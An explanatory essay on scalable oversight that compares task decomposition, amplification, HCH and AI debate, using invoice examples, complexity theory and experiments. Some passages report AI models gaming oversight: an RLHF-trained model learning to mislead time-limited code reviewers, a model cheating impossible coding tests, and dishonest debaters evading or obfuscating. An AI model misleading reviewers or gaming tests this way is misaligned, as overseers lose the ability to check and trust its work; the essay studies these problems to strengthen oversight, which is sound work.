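# Debate and task decomposition as ways to supervise AI reasoning, and whether debate benefits from criticism being easier than construction

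## The problem of supervising answers that cannot be checked directly

Scalable oversight methods let a weaker supervisor give accurate feedback on the work of a more capable AI. They are needed because developers train AI systems by having people rate answers and making the highly rated kind more common, which works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Two proposals from 2018 aim to keep this training working when raters can't do this unaided. Task decomposition answers a hard question by splitting it into easier questions and combining their answers. Debate has two AIs attack each other's claims in front of a judge, who decides which of them is right. The debate proposal in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Much of the argument about debate since then has concerned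 whether and when this claim is true.

The problem is older than either proposal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) framed it as a shortage of time, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Because that would take too long for every training example, they reward something quicker to check, such as the absence of visible dirt. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug then scores as well as one that cleans. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) moved the emphasis from time to skill, focusing on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) includes both problems. Extra time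 helps a supervisor find a mistake only if the supervisor has the skill to recognize it.

### How approval and correctness come apart

On many software teams, a colleague reviews a developer's code change, packaged as a pull request, before it goes into the product. Suppose an AI submits a pull request of two thousand lines and the reviewer has ten minutes. She reads the description, skims the files she knows, runs a few simple tests and approves it. If the AI's developers then train it on her approvals, it loses reward for the bugs her tests expose but not for the ones they miss. Training therefore removes only the bugs her tests expose, whether or not the AI intends this.

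Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a small version of that scenario in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of training on approval. They recruited ten students with Python experience, gave them ten minutes per program, and let them write and run their own tests. A pilot had shown that the students relied on a couple of simple tests each time, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. After training, the students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The students' error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and some were partly wrong yet passed every test the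 students wrote.

The models had seven billion parameters and are now outdated, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism, however, needs only a gap between what reviewers check and what is correct, and making a model larger does not close that gap. The reward for code was also a proxy for human approval, though a fair one, since it correlated with the students' ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one student's ratings and another's.

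Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a safety experiment implies about a future model. They argue that optimising for approval on such tasks concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that an AI's mistakes may also look unlike a person's. In their example, an agent builds a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) and names the file in a way that tips off the model under test, a mistake few human researchers would make or think to look for. They cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. They concede that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily, but they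 worry about harder tasks, where people can't.

Reviewers in workplaces are already short of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

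This is not evidence that the code got worse. The rates at which developers reverted changes and made quick follow-up fixes stayed flat. But those rates reflect only the defects that somebody notices, and a supervisor who approves work she cannot check has trouble with defects that go unnoticed.

Another AI can do much of the reviewing. At the company He and colleagues studied, automated review rose from about 19% of changes to about 84%. But this may not make it easier for developers to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company, where developers who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up. And if people simply accept an AI reviewer's judgments, they are relying on another system whose answers they cannot check.

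### Help from a system that the supervisor does not trust

The remaining option is to use the AI's abilities to help a person check its answers, without taking the AI's word for anything. Bowman and colleagues tested the simplest form of this. Their participants answered specialised exam questions, or questions about a long story they had no time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was tiny, with ten people and 100 questions per task, and the researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well unaided. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can help a supervisor even if it is not yet trustworthy.

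Free conversation offers no protection against an assistant that argues well for a wrong answer. Task decomposition and debate are meant to provide some by fixing in advance who may claim what and which claims a person looks at. Both remain research proposals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

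In both methods, the limited supervisor is the judge, whose verdict decides the reward. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) uses weaker language models instead of people, which makes experiments cheaper and faster.

### Claim trees and eight invoices

Both methods use a claim tree. The main claim is at the top, and it splits into supporting subclaims, which split again until the lowest claims, called leaves, are simple enough for the judge to decide directly. If each claim above the leaves has q subclaims and the tree has depth d, meaning that claims split d times, the tree has q^d leaves. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats each leaf as one question to a human, so checking everything takes q^d human judgements.

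Suppose an AI reports that eight invoices add up to $1,150. It supports the total with one figure for invoices 1–4 and another for invoices 5–8, then keeps halving each group down to single invoices. This gives a tree with q = 2 and d = 3, which has 8 leaves and 15 claims (nodes) in all. The judge can add, and can open an invoice to check the reported amount, but must do so sparingly because opening an invoice represents the use of scarce human judgement. The true total is $1,050, because the AI reported invoice 6 as $260 when it is for $160.

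| Splits so far | Number of claims | The false claim at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Invoices 1–8 come to $1,150 |
| 1 | 2 | Invoices 5–8 come to $600 |
| 2 | 4 | Invoices 5–6 come to $350 |
| 3 | 8 | Invoice 6 is for $260 |

Eleven of the fifteen claims are true, and every addition is correct, so a judge who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. The four false claims form a single path from the top of the tree to one leaf, and the error in that leaf is enough to make the total wrong. Li and colleagues make the general point that when a claim needs all of its subclaims to be right, a single error invalidates it, however many others are true.

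A good procedure for judging such a tree needs two properties. Completeness means that true claims can win, and soundness means that false claims lose. The hurried code reviewer has trouble with soundness. Either property is easy to get alone, since a judge can achieve completeness by approving everything or soundness by rejecting everything. Li and colleagues require both in a strong form. Someone who honestly defends a true claim must be able to win whatever the opponent does, and someone who honestly attacks a false claim must be able to win, with overwhelming probability, whatever the defender does.

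Task decomposition and debate are two ways to handle the invoices. Task decomposition builds the answer up from the individual invoices. All eight are opened, and their amounts are added in pairs, then in fours, then into a total. The version that trains a model to imitate a person working with copies of the model is called amplification. In debate, an opponent says which half is wrong at each split until one invoice is left, and the judge opens only that invoice.

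With three splits and eight invoices, the judge opens all eight when building up from the leaves, but only one when the opponent points to a branch at each split. With twenty splits, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, and building up means judging all of them. Pointing takes twenty choices by the opponent, and the judge still opens one invoice.

### What a limited judge can verify

Researchers use computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to describe which problems a judge could decide if debaters pointed out what to check. Three of its classes come up often.

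- P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question (its square, say, or its cube).
- NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check within such a number of steps, even if finding the proof might take vastly longer.
- PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way, however long it runs.

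Each class contains the one before it. Most computer scientists believe that each is strictly larger, though nobody has proved it.

The analogy treats the judge as an algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues ask which problems such a judge can answer correctly under different arrangements. If the judge works alone, it can solve problems in P. If an AI proposes an answer with supporting evidence and the judge only checks it, the judge can solve problems in NP. This corresponds to training on approval when all goes well, since the AI may do what the judge could not, but the judge must be able to verify the result. If two AIs of unlimited ability take turns arguing, and the number of turns also grows at most polynomially, the same judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE.

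A judge cannot directly check a count of the prime numbers below some huge number, because the judge can test any one number but not all of them. In a debate, the first AI states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the second AI says which half's count is wrong. The first AI then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains for the judge to test. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, the tree of possible splits has about 10^30 leaves, but the second AI makes only about a hundred choices.

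In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much the judge has to read. In their protocol, one side writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of a million elementary steps, the judge reads about 23 bits, of which twenty identify the disputed step and three show whether it is correct.

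Irving and colleagues warn that these are "analogies only." They do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE, and a human judge, unlike the algorithm in the theorems, can give the wrong verdict on a leaf. More importantly for comparing the two methods, the theorems also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent always knows which half is wrong.

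### Whether the opponent can find the leaf

In the eight-invoice example, an opponent who has read every invoice disputes 5–8, then 5–6, then invoice 6, and the judge rejects the false total. An opponent who has read none must guess which half to dispute at each of the three splits, and at even odds reaches invoice 6 one time in eight. The other seven times, the judge opens an invoice that matches its reported amount, and the false total stands. With twenty splits and one misreported amount, guessing succeeds about once in a million debates.

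When the opponent points to the error, the judge doesn't have to search for it, but the opponent does. Building up from the leaves needs no opponent, and nobody has to know in advance where the error lies. The judge (or whoever does the judge's work) will eventually reach invoice 6, but this method requires working through all q^d leaves.

An AI as capable as the one that made the claim may still miss the error. Li and colleagues caution that identifying the flawed subclaim may take much more computation than creating the subclaims did. Misreporting invoice 6 takes one false figure, but finding it may require opening eight invoices. In some false arguments, called obfuscated arguments, even the side that built the argument cannot say where the flaw is. If the opponent can find the bad leaf with a reasonable amount of computation, debate gets the right verdict from one human check, where full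 decomposition needs q^d. Otherwise, an honest opponent points to a sound leaf, and the judge accepts the false claim.

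## Task decomposition: building an answer from smaller questions

Task decomposition depends on someone who can split the question into easier parts and on correct answers to those parts, rather than on an opponent finding the flawed step, as in debate. The hope that this is possible is called the factored cognition hypothesis. It has stronger and weaker versions, but all of them hold that people can answer hard questions through small, mostly independent steps, each of which one person can do or check.

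With the eight invoices, the steps are easy to find. A different reader opens each invoice and reports its amount, without needing to know what the amount is for. Another person adds invoice 5 ($90) to invoice 6 ($160) and gets $250. Someone else adds the $250 for invoices 7–8 and gets $500. The last person adds the $550 for invoices 1–4 and gets $1,050, which contradicts the AI's total of $1,150.

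The work comes to eight readings and seven additions, one small task for each of the fifteen claims in the tree. In general, a tree with q subclaims per claim and d levels of splitting needs q^d readings and (q^d − 1)/(q − 1) combining steps. With two subclaims per claim and twenty levels, there are 1,048,576 leaves. At one minute per invoice, a single reader would need about 17,500 hours to read them, or almost nine years of full-time work. With three subclaims per claim, there would be about 3.5 billion leaves. Hiring more readers shortens the wait, since everyone on the same level can work at once, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings to pay for.

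### Amplification pays for one level at a time

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, which aims for the benefit of a huge tree without anyone having to work through it. A round has four steps:

1. A person takes a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion, and the person asks further subquestions in the same way.
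3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train the model to give that combined answer by itself.

The next round starts with the improved model. Step 4 trains the model, X, to predict the answers of Amplify^H(X), the team made up of a person, H, and several copies of X. As long as the team does better than the model alone, the model has better answers than its own to imitate, and improving the model improves the team.

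The model starts out answering at random, so the person gets no useful help and can answer only the simplest questions. In the invoice example, these are questions about a single invoice, which the person answers by opening it. Once the model has learned to imitate those answers, the person can ask it for the amounts on invoices 5 and 6 and add them. The model then learns to total pairs of invoices, then groups of four, and so on. Twenty doublings take it from one invoice to 1,048,576, and at each doubling the person only has to split a question in two and add two numbers. Christiano and colleagues describe the final model as an approximation of an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

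Few questions can be divided into smaller ones this neatly. Their more realistic example is comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person might ask the model which design costs less, whose needs each one serves, and what could go wrong. Weighing the answers takes value judgements, which the model should learn from how the person combines the answers. Copies of the model don't have to work together efficiently. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them.

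To save the person's time, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how the person chose subquestions and combined the answers. They tried the method on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a fixed reshuffling of 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. To find its place after 16 shuffles, one can ask for its place after 8, and then ask where an item starting from there would be after 8 more. The amplified model learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions and combined the answers, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for direct training.

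However, that procedure was a program written by people who already knew how to split the problems. The experiments show that the training loop can work when the split is known and the basic facts returned are correct. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

Amplification avoids doing q^d work by relying on what the model learned in earlier rounds. The person who totals invoices 1–8 sees only two figures, $550 and $500, and not the invoices themselves. If the model had learned to misread certain invoices, the wrong amounts would go into the totals for pairs, and the model would then train on totals for groups of four that included those errors. The finished model also doesn't come with a tree that someone could inspect, because the splits were used only to make training data, and the model may reach its answers in some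 other way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a safeguard in which the person, with the model's help, oversees the model each time the training target changes.

### HCH, the imagined limit

If the cycle went on forever and the model imitated perfectly, the result would be HCH. Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* by imagining a man called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is then consulting a copy of himself, who consults further copies, in an unlimited tree where each copy answers a question by putting subquestions to others. Nobody could build HCH, but it separates the worry that such a tree might not give good answers from the worry that training might not produce a model that behaves like the tree.

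Commenters asked how the recursion stops. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and nobody answers the question. It stops if each Hugh answers what he can and otherwise asks only about smaller pieces. paulfchristiano agreed that without an ordering like this, the definition doesn't define a unique HCH, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones. One commenter gave the example of an HCH whose answer brainwashes every Hugh who reads it into giving the same answer.

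A commenter also asked what a finite version could do, with ten levels of people who each have one day and ten subquestions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people and three million years of thinking. paulfchristiano guessed that it could get roughly from not knowing calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also refer each other to particular copies, though he added that most people aren't so optimistic. The commenter was unsure, because a day isn't even enough to get fluent in calculus. Extra people don't obviously fix this, since whoever puts the theory together still has to understand the parts.

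### Splitting the check instead of the answer

Amplification splits up the work of producing an answer, while recursive reward modelling, proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), splits up the work of evaluating one. In ordinary reward modelling, developers train a model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train an AI to give answers that this model rates highly. In the recursive version, AIs that have already learned simpler tasks in this way help people rate the answers of the next, more capable AI.

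The paper's example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take a person far too long, so helper AIs summarise the plot, check the spelling, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. The person then rates the novel using these reports. Most educated people could write such reports themselves, so they can also judge the quality of the helpers' reports, and these judgments are used to train the helpers.

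An AI trained like this could total the invoices by any method. One helper would check that it had counted every invoice once, and another would compare the amounts with the originals. This freedom is useful when the best way to solve a problem doesn't follow any split a person would think of. But the list of checks has to be complete, because if no helper looks for duplicates, an AI that counts an invoice twice isn't penalized. The paper also leaves open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the AI it helps train, or whether the process could dampen them.

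### How small errors add up

Errors matter most in a conjunctive tree, where the top answer is right only if every answer below it is right. Suppose each claim has two subclaims, each small task (reading a leaf or combining two answers) is done correctly 99% of the time, and errors are independent.

| Splits | Small tasks | Chance that all are right | Error rate needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
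| 3 | 15 | 86% | about 1 in 140 |
| 6 | 127 | 28% | about 1 in 1,200 |
| 10 | 2,047 | about 1 in 860 million | about 1 in 19,000 |

Repeating each task helps a great deal if the mistakes are independent. If three people do every task and the majority decides, the chance of a correct answer after ten splits rises from 1 in 860 million to 54%. With five people, it is 98%. But copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, and voting cannot correct a mistake they all make.

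EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on arithmetic problems with one, two or three levels of nesting. The model got 66%, 39% and 17% right when it worked in steps, and 15%, 4% and under 2% when it answered in one go. Working in steps helped a lot at every depth, but accuracy still fell by roughly half with each added level. A current model would do far better on these problems, but the last column of the table shows how quickly the required reliability rises.

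A model can also answer every subquestion correctly and still combine the answers incorrectly. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Press and colleagues in which a model got about 40% of questions wrong even when it had answered all of their subquestions correctly.

### Experiments from 2018 to 2023

Several experiments tested decomposition on messier material. They differ mostly in who had to work out how to divide the task, which does much to explain the results.

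In the hardest version of task decomposition, strangers had to work out for themselves how to break up the problem. *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes an experiment from the autumn of 2018 in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code before handing over to someone new. The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and solved four. One of them working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. On one problem, a chain of 41 people failed to fix a one-line bug, which was hard for anyone to find in ten minutes.

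A participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The best turns came when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans draw cautious conclusions because the players had little practice, the hours were spread thinly and unevenly over the problems, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. In a relay, people also work one after another, with no branches they could work on separately.

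The research organisation Ought (2020) had experts who already knew the answer do the decomposition. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, and supported the claim with a tree of subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review then rated individual steps without seeing the rest of the tree, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 ratings.

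Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level trees, the procedure classified 69% of claims correctly. It rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones, so its soundness was much better than its completeness. However, Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and other reasonable settings lowered accuracy to 59% or 55%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

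Some of the mistakes came from splitting the evidence into short quotations. One false claim, that a film features high-school activists, was supported by quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". The review as a whole suggested that they were older, but it was hard to find a short quotation that did. In other trees, the subclaims seemed to support the main claim but left out something essential. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. True claims could also be hard to support, because a reviewer can make it clear over two paragraphs that a film is good without writing any one sentence that would convince a judge.

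Some tasks can be split mechanically. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A simple program cut each book into pieces. The model summarised the pieces, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, working on one piece of text or one group of summaries at a time. Each example would have been over 50 times as expensive if they had needed to read the entire book first.

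This is the clearest demonstration that people can supervise work on material they have not read. The model could summarize books of hundreds of thousands of words, but its summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. They often left out important details or missed the broader context, as one would expect when nobody has seen the whole book. The pieces also weren't fully independent, because a passage from late in a novel may make little sense alone, so the researchers had to give the model its summaries of earlier passages.

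Reppert and colleagues had developers work out by trial and error how to split a task into steps. For example, a developer who wants a model to describe the placebo used in a medical trial might have it first find the relevant section of the paper and then write the description. The developer runs these steps on papers with known answers, traces each wrong answer to the step that failed, and splits or rewrites that step. Accuracy on papers held back for testing rose from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had stuck to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research. These are large gains, but the developers always had the correct answers to work from, which a supervisor who needs help checking an answer would not have.

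Decomposition therefore worked well where the split was obvious or where somebody could correct it against known answers. These experiments don't show whether it works in the case that matters most for oversight, where nobody knows the answer or has supplied the split. The language models they used are also years old. A current model would make fewer mistakes per step and could propose splits itself, so the percentages are a poor guide to what decomposition could do today. The difficulties people had in passing work to each other are less likely to have changed.

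### Is finding the split the hard part?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the relay was bound to fail because people are bad at dividing up intellectual work, as can be seen in companies. He grants that some tasks divide well, such as those on assembly lines. But a scheme for making AI safe has to handle every part of a hard problem, so it fails if there is even one part that people cannot divide without missing something crucial. Some splits may also produce subquestions that nobody can answer.

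Wentworth compares decomposition to writing a contract. A business owner knows what she wants and a lawyer knows the law. Even though both want a good contract, Wentworth expects them to write a worse one than an owner who knows the law herself. An engineer who shares his doubts has had a similar experience with product design. Ten people designing a product together explain things to each other until they understand much of the same material, and a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not do that.

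Wentworth also worries that someone far down a tree might ignore the question and send back an urgent message for the person at the top. If the message is persuasive, each level may pass it on whether or not it is true. A large enough tree will produce many such messages, and the most persuasive will tend to reach the top even if everybody means well.

Most of the replies to Wentworth argue that a tree of AI copies is not much like a company, because copies of one person want the same things, while economists blame much of the waste in organisations on conflicting interests. Wentworth answers that he has worked at startups where about twenty people shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He accepts a better reply, which is that a company has to teach its working methods to every employee, while developers who put the same model in every position have to teach them only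 once and so can use far more elaborate methods. If the case for HCH rests on this, he says, testing it on people should be a high priority.

Defenders also argue that a large enough tree of people could use strategies that no human organisation can. A hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a tree of 2^100 people. Wentworth replies that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that he would need a reason to expect the opposite at some enormous size.

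The relay's failure is little evidence for either side, since both expected it. Before anyone had played, one defender of decomposition predicted that ten-minute turns would be close to hopeless on one of the harder problems, with a slowdown of more than fifty times, but would have been much more optimistic about thirty-minute turns. A better test would use longer turns and players who had practised a shared method.

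### Whether a tree can replace long thought

Rafael Harth has tried to specify what an HCH tree loses by comparing a person in the tree, who has an hour, with someone who thinks about the same problem for a hundred years. Both split the problem into smaller ones, but the long thinker can learn from each answer and ask a better question millions of times, while the person in the tree has to stop after a few. Harth models this by assuming that each answer increases the person's current understanding by a fixed fraction c, so t answers multiply it by (1 + c)^t.

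If each answer increases understanding by half (c = 0.5) and the person in the tree has time for ten questions, their understanding grows about 58-fold. They can't solve a problem that requires it to grow a hundredfold, however good the answers from below are. The long thinker has to work out her own answers, so suppose she gains only a thousandth as much from each question. She overtakes the person in the tree after about 8,100 questions, with most of a century left.

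The person in the tree could ask the copies below which question to ask next. Harth doubts that this helps much, because finding the right question is often about as hard as solving the problem, and the copies would first have to hear everything the person has learned so far. The person can only pass this on as text, which is a poor way to convey a skill that takes many examples to learn. A copy three levels down might also discover something more important than the answer to its own question, and the person at the top may never hear of it. Harth tentatively concludes that HCH would not be superintelligent.

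One answer to him is that a tree of a billion people, or 10^30, wouldn't have to think like a person. It could try huge numbers of approaches and keep whatever works. This is convincing when success is easy to recognise. In a search for a mathematical proof, one good branch is enough, and errors in the others do no harm. The answer is much less convincing for a conjunctive question like the total of the invoices, where every extra person is another chance to make a mistake. It is also much less convincing when people can't tell a good answer from a persuasive one.

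Harth is more hopeful about debate because the judge doesn't have to work out how to divide the question. A debater who already has the answer can lay out the subclaims, and the judge only has to follow them.

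## Debate: following one disputed claim down to a checkable one

Irving and colleagues set debate up as a game between two AIs, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses.

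The judge's instructions could be as short as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. This may happen well after the judge first feels sure. Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii, because giving up Alaska concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

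A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, so the debate can stay on one line of argument. In competitive debating, by contrast, a team loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. The approach works less well when a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, since refuting one of them does little to weaken the case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should then state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the other side has overstated it.

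The same model plays both sides, and developers train it to win over many debates. Every improvement in Alice's arguments therefore gives Bob a harder opponent, as in the self-play that produced superhuman Go programs. People don't have to judge every debate, because a second model can learn to predict their verdicts. After training, a user can ask for an answer without any debate. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained to Filan (2021) that a single transcript proves little. A win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser was raising all the relevant criticisms, which training is meant to teach the model to do.

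### Three choices and one invoice

In the invoice example, Alice defends the false total of $1,150 and Bob defends the true total of $1,050. At each of the three splits, the judge adds Alice's two figures and Bob disputes one of them. The judge then opens invoice 6, which is for $100 less than Alice reported, and Bob wins.

Alice could have hidden the extra $100 elsewhere, but at least one of her figures would still be wrong. If she adds it to invoices 1–4, Bob disputes that half instead. If she spreads it evenly, at $12.50 per invoice, every invoice amount is wrong, and even an opponent who was guessing would win. If her figures don't add up to $1,150, the judge notices immediately. But if Alice starts from the true total, every figure she needs is true, and any invoice Bob leads the judge to will match her figure.

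In a tree with q subclaims per claim and d levels of splitting, the judge of a debate reads d × q subclaims, checks d times that a set of subclaims supports the claim above it, and decides one leaf. Full decomposition would have to decide all q^d leaves. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, the judge reads 60 subclaims and decides one leaf instead of a million.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a beginner who can count the final score can see which of two experts won a game. The result is good evidence about their moves only if both players are strong.

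### Why the judge can decide any question in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues' theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time, if both debaters play optimally. The idea is to split a long computation in half, as Alice split the invoices. Suppose a computer needs 100 bits of memory to store everything it keeps track of while answering a question. Those bits can be in only 2^100 states, or about 10^30. A computation that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so one that finishes must do so within about 10^30 steps.

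Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half must contain a mistake, because two correct halves would lead to the correct result. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice states the memory contents at its midpoint, and so on. After 100 rounds, only one step of the computation remains, and the judge checks it. The judge has read about 100 descriptions of 100 bits each, while the full computation is too long for any computer to finish.

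In logical terms, Alice's claim is true if there is a midpoint such that, for either half Bob chooses, there is another midpoint such that, for either half he chooses next, and so on until the judge can check a single step. A standard theorem shows that every PSPACE problem can take this alternating form:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and H is the judge's final check. Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does. The debate therefore gives the right verdict if neither side makes a mistake. The number of moves determines which problems it can settle.

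| Moves | The answer is "yes" if | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | the judge accepts the question as it stands | P |
| One | Alice has a move that the judge accepts | NP |
| Two | Alice has a move that the judge accepts whatever Bob replies | the next level above NP |
| Polynomially many | Alice has a move such that, for every reply, she has another, and so on until the judge accepts | PSPACE |

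A debate about where to go on holiday can take two moves. Alice names the best destination, Bob names the strongest rival, and the judge compares them. A tree that compared 1,024 destinations in pairs would have ten levels and 1,023 comparisons. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage of debate over amplification, though the advantage disappears if developers also train the part of the amplified system that asks subquestions to choose ones that expose wrong answers.

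Longer debates of this kind can't settle problems outside PSPACE. A computer could work out who wins by trying every possible continuation one at a time, using only about enough memory to hold one transcript.

The debaters need their unlimited computing power to know what the memory contains at each midpoint. Unless they have a shortcut, both must run the computation. At a billion billion steps per second, 2^100 steps would take about 40,000 years.

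*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) says this kind of result means that the answer is right if the model plays optimally, not that a person can verify it. A commenter on the essay objected that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on problems this hard, so a safety argument about optimal play doesn't cover any machine that people could build. Another replied that it is still useful to know the goal of training, just as a learning algorithm deserves more trust if somebody has proved that it would find the best strategy given unlimited data and computing power. Both points seem right. The theorem removes the worry that a weak judge makes it impossible to reward correct answers to hard questions, but it gives no guarantee about debaters that can actually exist. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest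 side needs only polynomially many steps.

The halving method also depends on each step having only one correct outcome. Suppose Alice simulates a series of dice rolls and reports a hundred sixes in a row. Each six is a possible roll, so Bob can't point to a wrong step, even though the whole series is extremely unlikely. The theorem still applies if the question fixes the random numbers in advance, but Irving and colleagues doubt that practical debaters could learn to play that version.

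### Closing the escape routes

The theory assumes that an honest debater can always force the discussion down to the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions in ordinary prose, dishonest debaters often evaded this by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or replying with questions of their own. One honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if an iceberg froze unevenly. The opponent asked what "the density varying" meant and then raised a different issue.

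The researchers responded with a structured format. Each debater gives an answer and two to four supporting claims, in at most 250 characters total, and then writes objections to the other side's claims. The other side concedes or contests each objection. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Both debaters write at the same time, so each has to build a case as well as attack the other's. In the earlier debates, an honest debater who only attacked could get stuck in a misleading framing of the problem.

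The judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so it can accept anything both sides agree on. The assumption will sometimes be false, but honesty is still the best strategy as long as it beats every dishonest strategy under a judge who makes this assumption. Barnes and colleagues worry more about how the assumption affects training. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a model that lies slightly less than before may get no reward for improving.

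*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes further changes, each aimed at a particular trick. One such trick is to mislead with claims that are all true. Suppose the question is how much a company owes, and invoice 8 duplicates invoice 7, for $125. Alice lists the eight amounts correctly and concludes that the company owes $1,050, when it owes $925. Bob can't dispute any of the amounts. The paper's remedy, called meta-debate, adds a question to every round about which answer is better, given the claims made in that round. Bob can dispute Alice's answer to that question by explaining that she counted one invoice twice.

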